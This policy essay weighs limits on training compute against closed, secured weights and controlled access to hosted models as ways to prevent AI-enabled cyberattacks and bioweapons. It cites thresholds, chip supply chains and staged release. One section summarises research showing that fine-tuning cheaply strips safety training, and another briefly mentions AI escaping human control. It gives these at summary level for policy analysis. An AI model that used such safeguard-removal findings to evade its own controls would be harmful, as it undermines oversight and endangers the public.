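# Restricting Training Compute, Model Weights or Access to AI Models: Which Best Prevents Misuse

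## The three restrictions and the ways a person can obtain a dangerous capability

Artificial intelligence (AI) models that write software and answer questions about laboratory work can also help people break into computer networks or make biological weapons. Governments and developers can try to prevent this by restricting the training of powerful models, access to a trained model's files, or what people may do with a model that a company runs for them. Specialists disagree about which restriction deserves the most effort, and much of the disagreement depends on facts about how developers make a model and how it reaches users.

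### From chips to a running model

The chain begins with specialised chips. Only a few firms design the chips, build the machines used to make them or fabricate them, and a single firm dominates some of these steps (Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*). Companies install the finished chips in data centres and either use them or rent them out.

A developer with enough chips can train a model. During training, the model processes vast quantities of text and other data, and after each mistake an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between the model's simple processing units. These strengths are numbers called the model weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, estimates that the main stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues,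 2026). Developing a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A later, less intensive stage adapts the model to particular tasks and often teaches it to refuse harmful requests.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Models improve fairly predictably as training compute rises, so lawmakers treat it as a rough sign of what a model can do. A compute threshold is an amount, such as 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, above which a legal duty or ban applies. Thresholds mostly concern frontier models, which are those at or near the highest general capability at the time. Training compute is becoming a less reliable sign of capability, partly because algorithmic progress (better methods) reduces the compute that a given capability requires. Bengio and colleagues also report that recent gains have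 come increasingly from the later stage of training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer.

Running a trained model, which is called inference, takes far less hardware than training it. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but can run on a few. Weights are also easy to move. Barnett puts those of the top open models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model and alter it.

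Control of the weights after training therefore matters a great deal. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. A closed model's weights stay with its developer or chosen hosts, and other people use it over the internet. Bengio and colleagues list seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use, through chat applications and programming interfaces, to models released with their training data and code and no limits on use. For misuse, the important distinction is whether outsiders can download the weights. Zhang (2026) explains in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that a developer who keeps the weights can update filters, cut off a user, watch for suspicious patterns or shut the system down, but loses all these options by publishing them. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI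 Safety* that some open-weight models need specialised hardware while others run on a personal device, and that most of the capable open-weight models are now Chinese, including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. The best American models are mostly closed.

### Five ways to get the capability

The most laborious way to obtain a dangerous capability is to train a model that has it. Training a leading general-purpose model costs the hundreds of millions of dollars already mentioned, but specialised models can be much cheaper. AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures, took fewer than 10^23 FLOP to train, which Heim and colleagues estimate is about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 needed. So the claim that ordinary people cannot train dangerous models is true of frontier models, but not of every tool a biologist might worry about.

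Downloading a model is easy by comparison. Once a developer has published the weights, anyone with the computing power can use the model for any purpose, including cyberattacks, as Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* The model may come with safeguards (trained refusals, filters and monitoring meant to stop it from helping with harm). But a user who holds the weights can remove these much more easily than a user of a closed model can, and no developer monitors how they use the model.

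Someone who steals a closed model's weights can use the model much as if it were open. According to the think tank RAND, quoted in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), weights are an attractive target because they hold the result of all the compute, data and research that went into the model, and in some cases a thief could use the full model at a tiny fraction of its training cost.

Many people don't need a model's weights. They send requests to a hosted model, and its answers may be enough for some harmful purposes, as the legal and policy outlet Just Security notes in distinguishing a model's weights from its outputs. Because these requests go through the developer, it can apply access control, which limits who may use a hosted model and for what. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, distinguish limits on use, such as a filter that rejects certain requests,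 from limits on users, such as identity checks against lists of known scammers or suspected terrorists. Developers of closed frontier models tend to combine several such measures. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists training methods, automatic content classifiers and enforcement of usage policies.

The least obvious way is distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher, so that the student gains part of the teacher's capability at lower cost. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who fine-tuned highly capable students on as few as 1,000 examples from state-of-the-art models. Distillation cannot make the student exceed the most capable existing models, but it can spread capabilities quickly, even from teachers whose weights are not public. However, the 1,000 examples refine a model that somebody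 has already trained at much greater expense, so a person without such a model has to download one first.

The table lists these five ways against the three restrictions. The restriction on weights has two distinct parts. Limits on publication constrain developers who would willingly release their weights, while security protects developers who want to keep theirs private.

| Way to obtain the capability | Restrict training | Restrict weights (no publication, security against theft) | Restrict access to hosted models |
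|---|---|---|---|
| Train a model | Blocks it, if the training run is large enough to detect | No effect | No effect |
| Download a model | Blocks it only if the developer never trains the model | Blocks it, until somebody publishes | No effect |
| Steal a model | Blocks it only if the developer never trains the model | Blocks it, if security holds | No effect |
| Use a hosted model | Blocks it only if the developer never trains the model | No effect | Blocks it, if checks and filters hold |
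| Distil a model | Blocks it only if nobody trains the teacher | Removes open-weight teachers and starting models | Hinders the collection of outputs from hosted teachers |

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a proposal for keeping dangerous AI from rogue actors, makes a similar division into "compute security" for chips, "information security" for weights and research, and "AI security" for models in use. Export controls, which require a government licence before goods, software or technology go to foreign countries or persons, can in principle restrict any of the three. The United States has applied them to chips and proposed them for weights. In June 2026 it also applied them to two hosted models, as Khawam (2026) describes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

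Restricting training has the advantage of being the only measure with some effect in every row. In four of the five rows, though, the effect is indirect. Zhang sorts potential attackers by money, and the richest tier starts at $10 million, far less than a frontier model costs to train. Nearly everyone who might misuse such a model therefore could not have trained it. A ban on large training runs protects against these people by stopping the few developers who would otherwise have trained the model and then published it, served it to customers or lost it to a thief.

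A training limit needs to cover every capable developer, because if one outside the rule publishes its model's weights, anyone can download them, including people in the countries that adopted the rule. The limit also doesn't affect models that already exist. Where a developer can be trusted to keep the weights secure and screen its users, a training limit gives up all the model's legitimate uses to prevent harm that milder measures might have prevented. Supporters of a training limit therefore have to argue that those measures will fail. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) argue along these lines in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*. They say that once powerful weights reach malicious actors or the public, preventing their use becomes very hard, so authorities could stop the spread by stopping the training.

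### Who misuses a model, and for what

Anderljung and Hazell define misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", which excludes accidents and incompetence. They concede that what counts as harmful is contested, but cyberattacks and biological weapons are among the clearest cases. In their "Misuse Chain", a person first needs certain capabilities, some from AI and some not, then the act causes harm by some route, and then society responds. All three restrictions act on the AI capabilities at the start of this chain, while software patches, vaccines and police work act at other points.

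Zhang's tiers are a rough guide to three kinds of actor. A lone novice has little knowledge of the field, ordinary consumer equipment and perhaps less than $1,000. A criminal group has a dozen or more people with separate roles, a budget that might reach several hundred thousand dollars, and someone who can run and modify a model on the group's own machines. A state has at least a hundred people on the task, its own facilities, tens of millions of dollars and as many months as it needs. Real actors won't always fit these types, as with Zhang's example of a small extremist cell that is short of money and equipment but has expert knowledge and plenty of patience.

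AI developers are often vague about who might misuse their models. Zhang reviewed the published safety policies of twelve companies. The start-up Magic gives one of the fuller descriptions, a malicious actor with the skill of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of compute. Other companies mention "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors without defining the terms, and the policies of Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no actor for either kind of harm.

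The vagueness matters because each actor will tend to obtain the capability in a different way. A novice will probably start with a hosted model, since that needs no hardware or technical skill. A criminal group has good reason to prefer downloading a model, because then there is no account to ban and no log of requests. It might also try to steal one. RAND's five-level scale of attackers, which Zhang reproduces, places cybercrime syndicates at the third level, below two levels of operation by leading cyber-capable institutions. A rich state can consider all five ways, and it is the only one of these actors that a training restriction might stop directly, if anybody can enforce the restriction against a state.

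The two harms also differ in how much of the work a model can do. A cyberattack is a malicious attempt to get into a computer system, network or device, for example to steal or destroy information. Nearly all of the work happens on computers, so a model can do much of it. Bengio and colleagues report that criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations, though defenders can use the same models to find and repair weaknesses first. A biological weapon is a pathogen or toxin released deliberately to cause disease, death or incapacitation. A model can supply knowledge and advice, but somebody still has to obtain materials and do the laboratory work. Bengio and colleagues find it hard to assess how much these practical barriers still prevent misuse. A restriction that does little to prevent ransomware attacks could conceivably do much more to stop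 a novice from making a biological weapon, or the reverse.

### What "more effective" could mean

Even if a restriction works exactly as its designers intended, whether it is more effective than another depends on how effectiveness is measured, and four measures give somewhat different results.

The most natural measure is harm prevented, meaning harm that would otherwise have happened. This depends partly on uplift, which is how much better a person does at a harmful task with a model than with the other means available. If a model adds little to a search engine and a textbook, keeping it from people prevents little harm. Likewise, banning someone from a hosted model achieves nothing if they can download an equally good one the same day.

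People who are denied access to a closed model often can't get the same capability elsewhere yet but will be able to before long, so the length of the delay counts separately. The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. For roughly that long, the closed model's access controls keep the capability from people who would otherwise have it. A year's delay could help a lot if defenders use it to patch software or prepare vaccines, and very little if they don't.

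Restrictions also reduce the benefit that legitimate users get from AI models. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and propose estimating it as the product of two ratios. The value ratio is the total harm from misuse divided by the total benefit from use. The targetedness ratio is, in effect, the share of the harm that a measure removes divided by the share of the benefit that it removes. The product is above 1 exactly when the measure removes more harm than benefit.

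Suppose a model's harm is a tenth of its benefit, and a measure's score is the harm it prevents divided by the benefit it removes. A narrow measure that removes 60% of the harm and 3% of the benefit scores 0.1 × 60/3, or 2. A blunt one that removes 90% of the harm and 30% of the benefit scores 0.1 × 90/30, or 0.3. It prevents more harm than the narrow measure, but the benefit lost outweighs the harm prevented. Anderljung and Hazell expect restrictions on capabilities to be blunter than measures that act later, because a developer seldom knows the context. For example, a question about how to break into a network may come from an attacker or from a firm the network's owner hired to test it. They still favour such restrictions when the potential harm is very large, later measures are not enough and there is a reasonably targeted way to intervene. Biological weapons plausibly meet the first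 two conditions, but whether they meet the third depends on the restriction.

The last measure is ease of enforcement, which covers how many parties someone has to watch, how visible a violation is and whether anyone can undo it. Large training runs are hard to hide because they need thousands of chips and a great deal of power in one place. A company can easily close a hosted account, but it first has to pick that account out from millions of others. No authority can call back copies of published weights. Barnett writes that even when a developer has kept a model private and wants to delete it, nobody can yet prove to an outsider that every copy is gone.

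## The case for restricting training compute

People who want governments to act at the training stage start from the fact that chips are physical objects and can't be copied, unlike datasets, algorithms and model weights, which anyone can copy quickly and in secret.

### Why chips are easier to control than software

In 2024 Heim and colleagues named four features that make compute easier to govern than the other inputs to AI. It is detectable, since large training runs are hard to hide. It is excludable, since a supplier or government can withhold chips from a particular buyer or take them away. It is quantifiable, since the number of chips, their speed and the hours they run limit how much training they can have done. Its supply is also concentrated, so a government needs the help of only a few firms to control it.

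Chips designed by Nvidia provide over 60% of the world's AI computing power, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Huawei's share is small but growing. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, and the think tank MacroPolo lists Samsung as the only other firm able to make such advanced chips at scale. Both depend on the Dutch company ASML, the sole supplier of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Each machine costs more than $150 million and takes 18 months to build. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI compute in late 2025, the research institute Epoch AI estimates.

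Some of these steps are better targets for regulation than others. Epoch AI found that the four largest AI chip designers used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of the advanced logic circuits produced. Phones, personal computers and networking equipment also use these circuits. A rule on memory or packaging would therefore affect little besides AI, while a rule on all advanced fabrication would disrupt much of the electronics industry.

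Control over chips allows measures milder than a ban. Heim and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could check the identity of customers who buy large amounts of compute. Data centre operators can also learn something about a customer's work without reading any data, because a cluster that serves users needs constant internet traffic, while one that trains a model mostly reads data stored on site. More speculatively, several parties could share the cryptographic keys needed to start a very large training run, much as some nuclear weapons need a code from a separate authority. Several of the underlying report's nineteen authors worked at OpenAI, which has an obvious interest in how governments regulate its competitors. The summary describes suspicion about this as healthy.

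### What a frontier training run takes

Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, a frontier model of 2025, cost $490 million and used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. The run took 246 million hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips, equivalent to about 100,000 chips running for 100 days. These estimates are rough because they rely on vague public statements by xAI. At about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, Grok 4's training run is the largest in Epoch's published findings, but other developers may have exceeded it without saying so. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose details such as training time for several of their largest models.

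Frontier training runs have grown quickly. Leaked data suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 older Nvidia chips for 90 to 100 days, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* The article also quotes an Epoch researcher's estimate that a run of 10^27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 chips. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, estimates that frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020 and that training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year. At that rate of cost growth, a frontier run a year after Grok 4 would cost around $1.7 billion.

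Few organisations can afford to train frontier models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had computing power equal to 1.7 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's frontier laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. But the number of developers that exceed any fixed compute threshold keeps growing. Epoch AI counts Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first model above 10^26 FLOP in its dataset, and extrapolates to about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A regulator who wants to watch only a handful of companies will have to keep raising the threshold, even if models at the old threshold are still dangerous.

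Developing a model also costs much more than its final training run. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that only about a tenth of this went on the final runs for released models. Most of the rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released. Final runs accounted for 23% of this spending at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers. The additional development costs make it even harder for a newcomer to reach the frontier first. A company that follows may get there much more cheaply if it can learn from the leader which experiments were worth running, though Denain and Wu find the evidence from the three companies inconclusive.

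### Barnett's argument for acting before training

Peter Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, gives the fullest argument for preventing the training of "catastrophically dangerous" models. Barnett's definition includes any model that could cause catastrophic harm directly, substantially help to build such a model, or be modified to do either. The possibility of modification matters for misuse because it means that training a model to refuse harmful requests isn't enough to make it count as safe.

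The argument starts with the fact that training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, while running it takes only a few. Authorities can therefore stop the training by watching the few large clusters of chips that exist, but to stop people from using the finished model they would have to watch every small cluster able to run it.

Ordinary training runs many copies of a model's weights on different chips and saves more along the way, so the finished model exists in more than one place. Barnett thinks somebody might extract the weights even if tamper-proof logs recorded the whole process, and this would be much easier for the developer than for an outsider. This is why nobody can yet prove to a rival government that they have deleted a model. Surveillance that began after training couldn't prove it either, because someone might already have taken a copy.

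So once such a model exists, authorities have to monitor inference. They could look for forbidden work, such as developing biological weapons, or verify that chips run only approved models. Either way, they would have to monitor even very small clusters, and Barnett thinks enforcement could become effectively impossible if the developer had published the weights. He concludes that preventing the training would be far less burdensome. Because nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it, he wants governments to act early and set conservative limits.

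The impossibility of proving that a model has been deleted is a serious problem for two governments that distrust each other, but it helps criminals or terrorists only if a copy escapes. The risk of misuse depends on how often developers publish their weights or lose them to thieves. Barnett's category of catastrophically dangerous models also leaves out most cybercrime, including models that do real damage by helping gangs extort money from hospitals.

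Barnett wants governments to keep the ability to stop AI development, though he doesn't ask them to stop it today. He fears they could lose that ability without noticing. He recommends that they locate existing chips, require new chips to report their location, limit exports of chipmaking equipment and fund research on hardware that can distinguish training from inference. These measures would cost far less than a ban, but they would do little against misuse until a government used the powers they preserve.

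### A ban above 10^24 FLOP

The regime Barnett has in mind comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a draft treaty he wrote with colleagues at the same institute. The treaty would have the United States and China lead a coalition that forbids any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither.

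To enforce this, the coalition would locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory and forbid anyone to keep computing power equal to more than 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The limit is far below the 100,000 chips of a frontier run, but a rough calculation explains it. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at its peak, and training might achieve a third of that. Sixteen would then take about three weeks to reach 10^22 FLOP, where a run needs approval, and about six years to reach 10^24, where runs are forbidden. The limit therefore would not stop a group from carrying out a run without the required approval, but it would make a forbidden run very slow.

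The draft also restricts research, because better methods would otherwise let developers reach dangerous capabilities without exceeding the compute threshold. Scher and colleagues admit that such restrictions are normally a bad idea. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can contribute to the relevant research, few enough for governments to check compliance through interviews, intelligence work and protection for whistleblowers. If a country refused to join or broke the rules, the coalition would start with export controls, diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt a project by other means.

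Nearly every country has to join the agreement. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China stopped without enforcing the rule elsewhere, the next country would probably take a couple of years to catch up. They concede that the political will for this is missing, and suggest starting with transparency measures and building up to the full agreement.

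Other advocates of a ban would set the threshold much higher. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which name a threshold. The draft by Scher and colleagues is the strictest. Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban training above 10^25 FLOP, while Miotti and Aguirre, in separate proposals, would ban it only above 10^27 FLOP. Grok 4 used 500 times as much compute as the strictest limit allows, but half of what Miotti and Aguirre would permit.

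The strictest version is a treaty meant mainly to stop the creation of superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than humans at every cognitive task. Its proponents think such a system might escape human control, and they present protection against misuse as a further benefit. The treaty would leave existing models in use, including the open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, trained with about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP respectively. It would not hinder an attacker who could do enough harm with one of these. It would prevent misuse only by stopping developers from building more capable models, so the size of the benefit depends on how much more those models would have helped attackers.

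### Denying chips to particular countries

Governments can keep chips from rivals instead of limiting their own developers. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a version of this policy in July 2026, after some people accused his company of wanting to ban open-weight models. He denied it and called for three measures: the United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and crack down on smuggling; it should act against industrial-scale distillation; and every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should undergo mandatory safety testing before release.

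Amodei mainly fears that an authoritarian government, above all China's, will build more powerful models than the United States and use them for military superiority or repression. He treats the misuse of models for cyberattacks and biological attacks as a secondary concern, alongside the risk that models themselves behave badly. He recommends chip controls chiefly to keep authoritarian governments from taking the lead, and says they also help "indirectly" with misuse by hampering developers whom American law can't reach. He relies on testing to address misuse directly.

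He thinks open-weight models may carry more risk than closed ones. But he sees no point in banning American businesses from using Chinese models, because the people who would misuse a model are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

Some evidence suggests that China is short of computing power. A November 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, which uses the company's own chips, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Chinese developers have still produced most of the capable open-weight models. Amodei attributes part of their success to distillation, which he says can bring the Chinese frontier to within a few months of the American one. Given his main fear, a lead of a few months may be valuable, but an attacker only needs a model that is good enough, from any country. Once a Chinese developer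 publishes one, the chip controls have delayed the attacker for as long as they delayed the developer.

Amodei and Barnett also disagree about when to intervene. Amodei would test models after training and before release. Barnett's reasoning implies that this is too late for a truly dangerous model, since the weights already exist and somebody might steal them. Amodei's plan works only if developers can withhold and secure any model that fails its tests. He acknowledges that it also needs China to take part in the testing, which he thinks may be possible because China, too, would suffer from a biological attack.

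Anthropic sells access to closed models and would gain if governments held back its Chinese competitors. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), critics of the company's wider position, including Trump administration adviser David Sacks, say that scrutiny of open-weight models could amount to regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect the largest companies from competition. Amodei's refusal to support a ban partly answers this criticism. Chip controls and action against distillation would still hurt his competitors, but that doesn't show they would fail to reduce misuse.

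### A threshold that only triggers testing

The mildest policy based on training compute does not forbid anything. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that a compute threshold should act as an initial filter. A developer that crosses it would have to notify the regulator and test the model, and the test results would help decide which safeguards the model needs. A regulator might require some precautions from the start but should be able to lift them if they prove unnecessary.

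Heim and Koessler agree with critics that training compute is a crude measure of risk. Tests of what a model can do would be better, but nobody can run them before the model exists. A developer can estimate training compute in advance and calculate it easily afterwards, and a cloud company can confirm the figure without the developer revealing trade secrets. Because compute is expensive, a compute threshold also spares small developers. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends thresholds mainly for this last reason. It responds to doubts like those of California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who asked in 2024 whether the law should look at a system's actual risks instead. But somebody has to decide which systems to examine for those risks, and without a filter far more developers would have to test their models.

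The table sets the main thresholds beside one another. The American order of 2023 is no longer in force.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Rule or proposal | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Scher and colleagues | Approval and monitoring |
| 10^24 | Scher and colleagues | Ban |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | Notification, testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity |
| 10^25 | Miotti; Aguirre | Licensing or monitoring |
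| 10^25 | Al Ramiah and colleagues | Ban |
| 10^26 | US Executive Order 14110 | Notification, and reports on tests and on the security of the weights |
| 10^27 | Miotti; Aguirre | Ban |

A developer who wants to train a model with 10^25 FLOP may face either paperwork and tests or a complete prohibition, depending on whose rule applies.

Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the compute used in the main stage of training, because later stages usually added about 1% to the total and at most about 14% in the large models they knew of. This advice has become weaker since 2024, because developers now put much more compute into reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem at length before it answers. Epoch AI reports that this compute has grown roughly tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for the main stage. A count that excludes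 it will miss a growing part of what makes a model capable. Including it doesn't fully solve the problem, because an operation used in reasoning training may raise capability much more than one used earlier, so a model could stay below the threshold and still outperform models above it.

A testing threshold helps a regulator decide which models need attention, but it does not prevent misuse by itself. If the tests reveal a dangerous capability, someone must still secure the weights or control who uses the model. Heim and Koessler would agree, since they present the threshold as the first stage of a larger system. Barnett would object that the model already exists by the time the tests begin.

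### Lost benefits and concentrated power

A cap on training would prevent people from using better models for medicine, science and ordinary work as well as for crime. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would mean giving up beneficial capabilities, perhaps for decades. They argue that the loss is smaller than it looks, because people could keep using existing models and developers could still build specialised systems, such as those for self-driving cars. They think the remaining loss is worth bearing because many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10%.

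That reply depends on the danger of losing control of AI. Scher and colleagues include cyberattacks and new biological weapons among the risks that humanity "can probably survive", so by their own account misuse is not what justifies a halt of this length. Someone who worries only about misuse has to weigh the lost benefits against a smaller harm. On that basis, a cap is hard to justify for ordinary cybercrime but easier to justify for a biological weapon that could start a pandemic, where one failure might outweigh years of benefits. Heim and colleagues, who call compute controls a blunt tool, would similarly use them in advance only against harms so large that no one could compensate the victims afterwards.

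The objection is much weaker against a testing threshold, which takes nothing from users unless a model fails its tests. Denying chips to one country falls in between, because it reduces the benefits for that country's people and for everyone who would have downloaded its models.

Control of compute also concentrates power. Heim and colleagues warn that intrusive control could infringe on civil liberties, expose private data and entrench authoritarian regimes. Companies might capture the regulator, and officials could use their power over who trains models as an economic and political weapon. The policy is also easier to abuse because it depends on a concentrated supply chain.

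Scher and colleagues answer that the alternative is worse. They expect that without a treaty, a private company will build superintelligence with little public oversight, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever made. They add that governments already inspect nuclear facilities and restrict some research, and that shared international control and narrow legal powers would limit abuse. This answer is reasonable for readers who expect superintelligence soon, but for others the comparison is with an extreme case and omits more modest policies that might also prevent misuse.

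Heim and colleagues make the more practical reply that controls should be narrow. They would exempt small-scale computing, check the identity only of customers who buy large amounts of compute directly, review thresholds regularly and let courts hear appeals. These protections suit a testing threshold but fit poorly with a strict cap, because a limit of 16 H100s would bring many university laboratories and start-ups under supervision. Barnett's advice would also restrict small buyers. To keep chips easy to track, he suggests limiting how many they can buy directly and having them rent computing power from large data centres, which would make them more dependent on the companies that already own most of the world's AI compute.

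## The case for keeping weights closed and controlling who uses a model

Barnett wants to stop dangerous training runs because he doubts that anyone can contain the finished model. Other specialists think developers can stop most criminals and terrorists from misusing a model if they keep its weights private and control who uses it and for what. Neither measure prevents much misuse without the other, though people often debate them as separate policies.

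### Why each measure depends on the other

Shevlane (2022) made this case in *Structured Access*, when OpenAI's GPT-3 was the main example. Structured access means letting people use a model without giving them a copy. Some laboratories that make DNA to order work the same way. The customer receives the DNA, but the laboratory keeps the machine and can refuse an order that looks dangerous.

A developer that wants to prevent misuse needs "use controls", which determine who may use the model and for what. It also needs to stop users from altering the model or building their own version, because they could then get around these controls. Someone who has the weights can retrain the model until it no longer refuses harmful requests, or give it to people the developer would have turned away.

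Keeping weights closed also does little to prevent misuse without controls on use. If anyone who opens an account can get the model's help with anything, most people who want to misuse it don't need the weights. Closed weights still have some value because the developer can add controls later, but until then they protect the developer's business more than they protect the public.

Shevlane thinks publishing only part of a model can't work as a middle way between releasing it and withholding it, and gives the example of DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot that sometimes produced offensive text. The researchers published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate text. Users who found substitute code online could use the full model, and the rest couldn't generate any text. Knowledge of how to run a model is equally useful for good and bad purposes, so withholding some of it can't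 prevent only the bad uses. A developer who runs the model for users can choose which requests to answer.

### What a developer gives up by publishing

A few months after Meta published Llama 2, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that some future models would be too dangerous to publish, at least at first. One of their main reasons was that release can't be undone. If a published model turns out to be dangerous, the developer can't withdraw it, ban the people misusing it or even find out who they are.

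The developer also cannot make anyone install an update. Users of ordinary open-source software install security fixes because the flaws endanger them. A flaw that lets a model help with a cyberattack mostly endangers other people, and a user who wants that help will keep the old version. Seger and colleagues accept that openness has usually helped defenders of ordinary software more than attackers, but they expect the balance to shift toward attackers for highly capable models, partly because flaws in a model take longer to study and are harder to fix.

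Safety training is also easy to remove once a model's weights are public. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access, collects the experimental results. Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training from a large version of Llama 2 for under $200 of compute. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) can weaken safeguards even when the examples are harmless. Zhan and colleagues removed protections from a closed model through the developer's own fine-tuning service, so closed weights don't guarantee safety. But removal is far cheaper when the weights are public, and nobody can reverse it. *CTC Sentinel* (2026), the journal of a counter-terrorism centre at the West Point military academy, concludes that safeguards can probably be removed from every open-weight model.

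Releasing a model's weights cannot be undone, which matters most when nobody is sure what the model can do. OpenAI reports that people have drawn increasingly strong cyber capabilities out of existing models by building better software around them and letting them compute for longer. A model that seemed safe at release may therefore become more dangerous without any change to its weights. Since a developer cannot withdraw published weights, it is safer to wait, and the developer can still publish them later. A developer can disable a hosted model, though this is a crude remedy. Khawam recounts that Anthropic disabled two models for all its customers in June 2026 after an American export directive.

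*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) admits that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but says that governments shouldn't take this as proof of safety. That is fair, but the same reasoning could justify withholding any model, so anyone who makes the argument needs a way to decide which models are dangerous enough to withhold.

### Which models to withhold

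Most people who want limits on publishing weights don't want them for every model. In Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good and thinks tests should determine whether a particular open model adds risk. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks whether or not they publish the weights. Even Thinking Machines, which publishes its own models, says in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that releasing weights indiscriminately isn't safe.

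Tests done before a model's weights are published have to consider what the model could do once somebody removes its safeguards. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, recommends giving auditors full access to an open-weight model so that they can estimate the worst harm it could do after modification. Thinking Machines ran a similar test on its Inkling models. It trained versions that complied with harmful requests and tested how much they could help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. These versions gave no more help than existing open-weight models, so the company published the originals. Tests of stronger models may give a different result. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that some models might enable acute misuse if released with open weights, whatever safeguards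 they carry.

Someone then has to decide how much danger is too much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares the limits developers have set for themselves. Meta's framework forbids release of a model whose risk is "High" and stops development at "Critical". The Emirati company G42 considers open release only at the lowest of its four levels. From the second level up, it requires real-time monitoring, which it couldn't do once people had downloaded the model. A forum post, *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, discusses a more specific threshold from Anthropic's policy, which a model meets if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use CBRN weapons.

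A developer can judge a model's danger in absolute terms or relative to what people can already get. If a rival has published a similar dangerous model, an absolute standard would still keep the new one private, while a relative standard could allow its release. Thinking Machines made a relative judgement, asking mainly whether release would add to the risk from models that anyone could already download. This makes sense for a single decision, because withholding a model that matches a downloadable one prevents almost no misuse. As a general rule, however, it lets the least careful developer set the standard for everyone, because each dangerous release makes the next one seem to add little risk.

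A developer can also widen access to a model in stages, rather than keeping it secret or publishing it immediately. Thinking Machines describes a release that might begin with a few vetted users, expand to monitored public access, and then let customers fine-tune the model on the company's servers. Publishing the weights comes last, if at all, and each step depends on what the developer learned from the one before. Anthropic's Project Glasswing was an early stage of this kind. In April 2026 the company reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers, and it gave a small group of trusted organisations early access so they could prepare their defences.

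Özcan and colleagues also want stricter conditions for more capable models. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* adds that some weights might in future go only to verified users. This seems the weakest form of staged release because, as Shevlane observes, information is easy to pass on. A developer who gives the weights to a thousand verified people has to trust all of them to keep the files secure.

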